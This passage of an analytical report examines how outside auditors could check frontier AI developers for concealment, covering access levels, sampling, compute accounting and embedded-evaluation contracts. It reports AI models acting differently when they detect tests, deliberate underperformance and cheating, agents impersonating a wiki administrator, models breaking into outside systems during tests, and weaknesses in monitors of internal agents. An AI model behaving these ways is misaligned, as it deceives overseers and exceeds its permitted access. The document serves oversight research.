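Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, but stress that these are loose guesses. A developer with revenue above $500 million can afford any of them. Scarce expertise and companies' reluctance to give auditors access are more likely obstacles. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That is a sensible start, but a regulator whose main worry is concealment shouldn't treat AAL-2 as the final goal.

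### What auditors have achieved since January 2026

Auditors have since gained much more access to developers, though still less than AAL-3 requires. In its spring pilot with four developers, METR assessed companies instead of single models. It tested internal models, read their unedited reasoning, and received confidential information about how each company used and monitored AI. This approach addresses the flagship problem better than any test of a public product.

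*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts to put evaluators inside a developer. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack on narrow terms. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers worked through seven questions agreed in advance, without being able to query the main model involved and without direct access to relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

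The autumn's arrangements are longer. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. At OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work as covering training, testing and internal use, under "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but suspects that the company is replacing Altman's promise with the weaker one it made in the White House accord.

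Judged by duration and access, most of this work is around AAL-2. Anthropic's arrangement may go further, but an employee's access is less than AAL-3 requires. Charnock and colleagues define the benchmark for such access as what a senior alignment researcher, or an employee doing similar risk assessments, can see. That person might not know about a promise the head of safety made at an industry workshop. An AAL-3 auditor could demand any messages about it, but no auditor is publicly known to have that authority at any frontier developer.

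### How far an auditor can see into a model

With black-box access, an auditor can send prompts to a model and read its answers, as an ordinary customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer.

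People use these labels loosely. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 access as black-box but include written reasoning and word probabilities, which their own glossary counts as grey-box. An audit plan should therefore list exactly what the auditor can access. The labels also cover only access to the model, so an auditor could have all the weights without having seen any of the developer's emails.

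Stephen Casper and colleagues, working with Apollo Research, argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits. Apollo's short *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors should establish why a model behaves as it does as well as how it behaves, and that they can be more confident it is safe if they have examined its internals.

A more urgent reason has since appeared. Models can often tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed its remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who can only send prompts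 can't run this experiment.

Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unstated awareness of a test at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned a test at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This rule is useful to drafters because they don't have to update it as the technology changes. But if a developer's own testers never look inside the model, the rule doesn't require the developer to let outside evaluators do so.

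### Trading access against data and computing

Since developers resist giving deep access, a planner needs to know how much an auditor loses without it, and whether more queries or more computing power could make up for the loss. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small neural networks, or probes, as auditors. They varied how deeply each probe could access a model, how many queries it got, and how many adjustable parameters it had, their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

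| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How large is the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups? | Does the response that the developer handed over belong to this input or to another one? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
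| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then internal states at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and computing | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

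A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as "hire" and "reject", and its hidden layers are the stages of calculation between input and answer. If a classifier selects 60% of one group and 45% of another, its fairness gap is 0.15. Deeper access reduced the average error in estimating this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. It makes sense that deeper access helped so little, since the gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers, which an auditor can see from outside.

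The manipulation task is the closest to deliberate deception by a developer. It simulates a case where an auditor submits one job applicant's details and the developer secretly returns the model's response to another applicant, chosen so that the decision flips but the model's confidence looks much the same. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes given only the final decision stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model. These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so even a probe with access to every layer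 often rated an honest response as more suspicious than a manipulated one.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised probes' scores for detecting lies by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes scored 0.92 with that layer and 100 transcripts, 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the layer, and 0.98 with the layer and 3,000 transcripts. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suits one developer's model may be too weak for another's.

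The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained them on models instructed to deceive, then tested them on other cases, such as a model that falsely denies knowing something when a user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one type of lie it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Extra training transcripts often made these scores slightly worse, perhaps because they fitted the probes too closely to one kind of lie. For an auditor, this result is more important than the 0.99, because the lie that matters may be of a kind nobody has collected examples of.

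The study's numbers should not go into a contract. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five input numbers and learned from synthetic data, so they were tiny compared with any frontier model. The manipulation task didn't include a developer that forges the hidden layers. The language models were real, but the transcripts came from a benchmark. The contour plots show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, so all the results are optimistic, though a better auditing method might beat them with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also varied only access to models, so they don't estimate what an auditor gains from logs, documents or interviews. It is still useful to ask which resource is the bottleneck for each audit question. An auditor checking for discrimination can give up access to the hidden layers in return for more queries, but one who suspects the developer of doctoring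 answers needs that access.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose Cedar claims that it never uses an unreleased model internally without monitoring. The auditor and Cedar first have to agree on what the words cover. If "uses" excludes safety tests, the claim could be true even if agents in a test attack another company, as OpenAI's did in July. "Unreleased" should include abandoned and half-trained models.

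"Monitoring" needs the most care. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates the claim that monitors run everywhere from the claims that they would detect a rogue agent and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Developers often build monitors from their own models, so that trust can't be taken for granted. Charnock and colleagues would also check whether staff review the alerts. Read literally, Cedar's claim covers only whether some monitor is always running.

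Say Cedar has 40 internal deployments and one of them breaks the rule. An infrastructure team runs an old research model on a separate computing cluster, without a monitor.

An AAL-1 auditor tests one system over a few weeks, reads the monitoring policy and gets a signed statement from Cedar. The auditor can report that the policy exists and that the tested system appears to follow it, but can only repeat what Cedar said about the other 39 deployments.

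At AAL-2, the auditor gets Cedar's list of deployments, interviews staff in several departments and checks ten deployments chosen at random. The sample has a 75% chance of missing the old model if it is on the list, and is certain to miss it if it isn't. An engineer may still mention the model, or the computing records may look odd. The auditor can conclude that the ten deployments had working monitors and that nothing else pointed to an exception.

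An AAL-3 auditor can compare all of Cedar's recorded computing use with its declared deployments. If 3% of the processor time matches no declared deployment, Cedar has to explain it, and the auditor learns of the cluster. If the auditor finds no such gap, it can conclude that Cedar had no unmonitored computing use above an agreed amount anywhere in the company during the period. The auditor could still miss very small jobs, or a cluster whose records Cedar had falsified skilfully.

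At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that Cedar has tried to do that. Hardware that proves what it is running, surprise visits and a second team that shares nothing with the first would make even a small job hard to hide. Some doubt would remain about evasion methods that nobody has thought of.

Disproving Cedar's claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. A single unmonitored deployment would disprove it, and an AAL-1 auditor might learn of one from a remark in an interview. A low-assurance audit can therefore provide strong evidence that a claim like this is false, but only weak evidence that it is true.

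### When a finding expires

METR's conclusion about rogue deployments applied to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. Citing the finding in December as a description of the present would go against METR's warning.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions on which each finding rests, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. When one of these changes materially, the finding should lapse or carry a warning until somebody reviews it. How often auditors should review something depends on how fast it changes. Governance and safety culture need a deep review once or twice a year, while a training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Settings that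 can change daily need automatic monitoring.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests similar triggers for new tests, including new tools, specialised fine-tuning, and longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. It also includes outside developments, because a third party may release a technique that improves an existing model's capabilities. This can make earlier findings out of date even if the developer has changed nothing.

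For Cedar, the auditor might write that the conclusion lapses after 90 days, or earlier if Cedar trains another large model, gives its agents new permissions, replaces a monitor or opens a computing cluster. Listing specific events leaves less room for argument than a general duty to report material changes. Developers will be tempted to call any change minor, and Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed on what counts as material.

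Charnock and colleagues prefer that evaluators work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Where that isn't possible yet, they suggest periodic reviews of flexible length, with follow-ups after serious incidents. They also list unannounced assessments as an option. Unannounced assessments are valuable against concealment because a developer that knows when the auditor is coming can switch on its monitors just beforehand.

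Findings about past events remain true even if the developer later changes its products. For example, Birch's model switched off the log in 23 of 200 runs in February, and a manager decided in March to leave out the test. An auditor investigating concealment works largely with such facts and can establish them long afterwards, provided that the records still exist and nobody has altered them.

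## Checking whether a developer's evidence is true

An auditor who visits Birch in October to find out what happened to the log test in February depends on Birch for the files, the servers and the staff. Birch may have kept accurate records, lost some of them, or altered them before the visit. To tell which, the auditor has to check what Birch provides against evidence that Birch did not prepare for the audit.

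Current evaluations do rather little to check whether a developer's evidence is true. When METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. This approach is reasonable for a preliminary look at a model's abilities, but a developer that was hiding something would be supplying most of the evidence.

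### Picking the records

The auditor first asks for lists of every test run since January, every model version, and every meeting about a release, then chooses which documents to read.

The lists may be incomplete, so accountants check them in both directions. They confirm that an entry is real by looking for the document behind it. They also check for omissions by taking a document from elsewhere, such as a supplier's delivery note, and looking for it on the list. At Birch, the auditor could find a meeting about the log test in an engineer's calendar and check whether Birch listed it.

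A developer's list of incidents can be incomplete even if nobody is dishonest. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while assembling files for METR, before METR had read any of them, and it led them to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

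### How many records to read

Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so auditors draw random samples. Suppose a fraction *p* of a developer's files are of the kind the auditor is looking for, such as failed test runs that the company left out of its report. A file drawn at random is of some other kind with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditor draws *n* files from a very large collection, the chance that all of them are of some other kind is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one of the right kind is the remainder:

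1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so the auditor needs at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) draws.

| Share of files of this kind | Random draws for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answers. The size of a large collection hardly matters, so 299 draws work as well for 50 million files as for one million. In a small collection, the formula slightly underestimates the chance of finding a problem. If one of Cedar's 40 deployments is bad, the formula gives ten draws a 22% chance of finding it, but the true chance is 25%.

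The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every relevant file. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs 598 draws instead of 299, because the files are in effect half as common. The same is true of the AI agents that auditors increasingly use for this work.

These figures are meaningless if the company chooses which files the auditor can sample. Suppose Birch has 100,000 files, including 1,000 failed runs that it left out of its report. It gives the auditor 5,000 files, none of them from those 1,000. The auditor draws 299 of the 5,000 at random, finds no failed runs, and reports 95% confidence that they make up less than 1% of Birch's files. The auditor had no chance of finding one, even by reading all 5,000. To prevent this, Birch should number every file and register a hash of the list before anyone picks the random numbers. Birch then can't remove a file after learning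 that the auditor will read it.

Random sampling can reveal habits but is likely to miss a single event. If each of Anthropic's four incidents filled one transcript, a random sample would have needed about 254 million of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A pact among four heads of safety may have left only one email as evidence. An auditor looking for it should read all the records within a narrow range, such as every message the four sent between 6 and 10 March.

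### Rerunning tests and adding up computing time

The auditor next repeats some of the developer's tests, again choosing which ones. Suppose Birch claims that its model switched off the log in 3 of 200 runs, when it really did so in 23. The auditor runs the test 100 more times, and the model switches off the log in 11 of them. If Birch's figure of 1.5% were right, the chance of seeing 11 or more would be less than one in a million. Birch may have an innocent explanation, such as a different prompt or an earlier version of the model, so the auditor needs the exact set-up as well as the score.

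A model can also make the evidence misleading without its developer's knowledge, by deliberately underperforming on tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Those answers are still the developer's own claims, so an auditor who suspects concealment should check a few of them against the training records.

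Rerunning tests can't reveal a model that the developer never mentioned, but training a large model takes a lot of computing time, and somebody has to pay for it. The auditor can therefore compare the total with the uses that the developer has declared. If Dogwood rents 100,000 AI chips for 90 days, the accounts might look like this:

| Dogwood's computing over 90 days | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
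| Total on the cloud supplier's invoices | 216 |
| Two registered training runs | 118 |
| Serving customers | 61 |
| Declared experiments and tests | 19 |
| Idle or under repair | 11 |
| Unexplained | 7 |

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 7 million chip-hours come to about 10²⁵ operations, which is around the EU's threshold for safety duties. The missing hours could be an undeclared model or thousands of small unrecorded experiments, and the logs of individual jobs should show which. Dogwood could also hide a training run by labelling it "experiments" or "idle". The auditor should therefore sample the jobs labelled "experiments" and check the hours labelled "idle" against electricity use, because a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.

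For its autumn study at Anthropic, METR planned a narrower check of how the company divided its computing between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A developer that can cancel a check midway can do so because of what the auditor is about to find, though this cancellation is not evidence that the figures were bad.

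### Interviews and the model on sale

Files rarely record why somebody made a decision, so auditors also talk to people. METR held about fifteen interviews during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. An auditor looking for concealment should interview staff one at a time, without their managers, and schedule the interviews close enough together that staff can't compare answers between them.

At Alder, the auditor would ask the engineer who ran the log test and the manager who cut it from the report the same routine questions, such as when they first saw the result and who else knew. Honest people often disagree about dates, so a mismatch is mostly a reason to check the emails. Identical wording is more suspicious, and if both describe the test as "methodologically immature", they have probably rehearsed. The auditor would also ask everyone which missing test they would have put in the report.

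The last job is to confirm that customers get the model the auditor examined. Car regulators learned this the hard way. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagens on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than in the laboratory. An AI auditor can do something similar by buying access through an ordinary customer account:

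1. Send a few hundred prompts to the registered model on two machines that the auditor controls, and count how often the answers match. Rounding differs between machines, so the rate may be 97% rather than 100%.
2. Send the same prompts to the public service and compare its answers with those of the registered model.
3. If only 80% match, ask the developer what has changed. It may have swapped the model, or only rewritten its standing instructions.
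4. Repeat the comparison at unpredictable times, since the developer could switch models the day after the first one.

The auditor should send the prompts directly to the model. A developer that passes on the answers could replace them with different ones, as in the manipulation that Goyal and colleagues simulated.

### Genuine records that give a false picture

A developer can mislead an auditor without forging anything, by choosing which genuine records to hand over. The results of a hiring tool that two departments use could look like this:

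| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 160 of 400 | 156 of 400 | 0.98 |
| Engineering | 240 of 600 | 144 of 600 | 0.60 |
| Both | 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 |

If the company hands over only the sales records, the tool looks almost perfectly fair. The auditor can catch this by asking how many people the tool has scored. The total is 2,000, but the company supplied records on only 800.

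Safety tests allow a similar trick, because a developer can repeat a test until it likes the result. Birch's model fails 11.5% of the time, so a batch of 20 runs has a 9% chance of containing no failures. If Birch runs ten batches, it has about a 60% chance of getting at least one with no failures. It could then publish that batch with authentic transcripts, although the computing logs would show the other nine.

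The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of data. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other defensible ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published this range, but a company that preferred one end of it could have published only that figure and defended every step of the analysis. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked. Auditors should also do this before they see the data, or they too will be tempted to pick the method that gives the result they prefer.

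Small errors deserve attention when they favour the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing response as a "no", and also objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. Keeping the original review available is good practice because a developer's corrected report no longer shows the errors the auditor caught.

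A summary can also mislead when every word of it is true. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had less than doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An auditor needs both versions to notice this. Anthropic had already shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

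### Comparing developers with each other and with outsiders

An auditor who examines only Alder finds one missing test and one manager who removed it. The omission looks less like one manager's decision once somebody compares all four companies, especially if other businesses also have records of the test. Suppose a small testing firm sold the log test to all four, and the auditors can see what suppliers, customers and insurers know.

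| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log test in the safety report | No | No | No | No |
| Testing firm's sales records | Bought in January | Bought in January | Bought in January | Bought in January |
| Cloud supplier's bill for a simulated network in February | 9 days | 6 days | 8 days | 6 days |
| Outsiders who heard about the failure | None | Its insurer | A bank that asked | Its insurer |

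The suppliers kept their records to get paid, and none of the developers can edit them. Birch and Dogwood were candid with their insurers because a false answer on an application could void their cover. This evidence therefore shows that four companies ran a test that none of them reported, and that three considered the result important enough to mention to somebody. Outsiders may owe the developers confidentiality, so before fieldwork starts, the auditor should get each developer's written permission to question those outsiders.

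A test missing from several companies' reports is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove coordination. If four companies each run the same 50 tests and independently leave out a random 30%, the chance that all four omit any given test is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. The chance that at least one of the 50 is missing from all four reports is therefore about one in three. In practice, companies omit tests that make them look bad, and these tend to be the same tests for all of them, so uncoordinated overlap is even more likely.

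Comparing developers can also correct a conclusion about one of them. When METR included models from all developers in its index, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The two explanations have very different implications, and a study of Anthropic's scores alone would not have raised the question.

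Sometimes the only record a developer can't control belongs to an outsider. OpenAI's agents posted on an outside wiki, where the edit history showed them using an administrator's name from 26 May. For one account, they replaced a letter in the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the episode for many months before it became public in September. An auditor could test that claim by comparing the dates on the wiki with OpenAI's internal messages.

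METR was well placed to compare developers during its spring pilot, when it examined four of them in the same month, but it tried not to invite comparisons. If developers won't accept a common auditor, each company's auditor could fill in the same grid of tests and send the completed grid to a regulator. The regulator would see which boxes are empty at all four companies without receiving any company's model weights or prompts.

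### Checking what neither side will show

Some checks stall because the developer and the auditor both have secrets. Cedar won't hand over its model's weights, and the auditor won't hand over the test questions because Cedar could train on them.

One solution is secure hardware, meaning a processor that can run a program in a sealed part of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. Cedar and the auditor agree on a program that loads the weights, runs the model on the auditor's questions and releases only the score. Each checks the signed hash to confirm that the chip is running that program, then sends in its own material encrypted. The program can also hash the weights so that the auditor can compare that hash with the registry entry.

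The model runs at close to normal speed, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In 2025, academic researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that monitored the traffic between processor and memory and recovered signing keys. Using such a device requires physical access to the machine, and a dishonest developer may own the data centre that houses it.

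A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. It convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a developer prove which model produced an answer. One use is to catch a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. In outline:

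1. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, which works like a registered hash.
2. The model answers a prompt.
3. The developer calculates a short proof that the committed model gives this answer to this prompt.
4. A customer or auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

A short proof can be enough to check a calculation with billions of steps. Many proof systems achieve this by encoding the calculation so that one wrong step changes a large share of the encoded version. If a false answer changes half of it, 40 random checks will all miss the problem about one time in a trillion. This is the same principle as the auditor's sampling, but *p* is now a half instead of 1%.

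Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a computing overhead of 70 to 95 times for proofs, which rules out proving every answer. An auditor could check a sample instead. The developer would first commit to all its answers, and the auditor would then demand proofs for one in every thousand, chosen at random. This would add roughly 7 to 10% to the total computation. If Cedar used an unregistered model for 1% of its answers, proofs for 299 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

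FlashProve is still a prototype, designed for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. Even a perfect version would prove only which model gave an answer. The model could still be unsafe, and the developer could be running another one that it never committed to. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could be one of a set of tools for verifying limits on the pace of AI development. The other tools would have to include something like Dogwood's chip-hour accounts.

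### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much experts can learn without fieldwork. The report, published in August, covers models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from very low to low.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. It also expects safeguards such as monitoring to prevent catastrophe in most cases, but thinks they would be only "somewhat likely" to work if the misalignment were both unknown and pervasive.

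Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of that report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and began it before Anthropic announced deeper access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

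METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. Each new model is likely to be more capable than the last, so a developer that relies on limited capabilities to show that risk is low has to make its case again each time.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not rule out misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for ruling it out confidently, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would probably have produced it even when the risk was high. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the method gives a result of "low" whenever the risk is low but also 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" result should then reduce the reader's estimate only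 to about 7%.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not change the verdict that the risk was low, since it depended mainly on the models' limits. But someone who read only the public version could have accepted that verdict because the monitoring seemed good, and would have kept trusting the monitoring as the models improved.

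Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because descriptions of what a monitor misses can help people or models evade it. Anthropic also showed METR evidence that weakened its own case, which a company trying to deceive its reviewers would be unlikely to do. Still, METR saw only the examples that Anthropic chose to include. To learn how often the monitors fail, an outsider would have to read a random sample of all the transcripts the monitors had passed as harmless.

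## Negotiating independence and the right to publish

Outsiders sign a contract with the developer before the audit starts, and its terms determine whether they can read such a sample and tell anyone what is in it. A developer with something to hide can hide it most easily at this stage. If Birch's auditor has already agreed not to open a file or quote an engineer, Birch does not need to forge the file or coach the engineer.

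### From September's promises to November's contracts

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that by mid-October both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The article relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks and describes bargaining positions, which can differ a lot from the final terms.

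The final terms at OpenAI are partly public. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and some of them published their own accounts.

- Apollo Research's team of six will spend its four months examining whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans two public reports.
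- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task. The two sides intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have agreed only preliminarily on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.
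- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it does seem closer to consultancy than to an audit.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo had also found that its pilot fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. No binding standards exist, but evaluators had published fairly specific proposals two months earlier.

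### What the evaluators had asked for

On 18 September more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation groups, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every frontier developer to accept five conditions:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make a payment depend on the findings.
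2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them tell the public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. They can also speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. Developers don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, for example by suing, and evaluators' funding doesn't dry up when they reach one.
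5. Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, and talk to staff candidly and one to one.

The signatories cite an earlier Forum standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to record such conditions. METR used AEF-1 in its spring pilot with four developers, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. A common format lets readers compare two reports and see, for example, that only one auditor was free to publish.

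Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, starts from the developer's safety claims. The developer states what it believes about its models, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify those claims and publish the result. This gives the audit a definite question, as with Cedar's claim about monitoring. It also lets the developer choose claims it expects the evaluators to verify, so an auditor should be able to add others. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on real decisions.

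The table below compares the terms at OpenAI with the Forum's conditions. The last column covers the investigation of last summer's Hugging Face attack, which happened before anyone had made these promises.

| | Forum's conditions | Apollo Research | Transluce | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Not specified | Six people, four months | Six weeks | Three people, six days |
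| Access | Same as senior risk staff | "Selected" models, data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Enough for seven agreed questions; no queries to the main model |
| What the developer may redact | Five listed kinds of sensitive material, for a limited time | Confidential information, but no finding merely for being unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Any non-public information |

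### Scope and access

Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were in dispute over the word "selected" in Apollo's terms. In November OpenAI had described the first stage as covering selected models and training checkpoints, relevant data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, and researchers who could explain them. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called that a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended, and was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

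The dispute is unresolved, and both men may be describing the same offer. "Selected" can mean thirty models or one, and "initial" doesn't specify when the rest will follow. But access to part of one model's training directly addresses only the first of Apollo's four questions. Apollo can't use it to determine whether models attempt subversion when staff use them. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access was too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it was meant to assess.

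A contract can prevent this kind of argument with an annex that names every model, dataset and system and gives the date on which access begins. It can also treat any later request from the auditor as granted unless the developer refuses it in writing within, say, five working days. Transluce has part of this protection. OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If Birch's auditor reported refusals in the same way and Birch refused a request for the February test records, readers would learn that the records existed and that Birch had withheld them.

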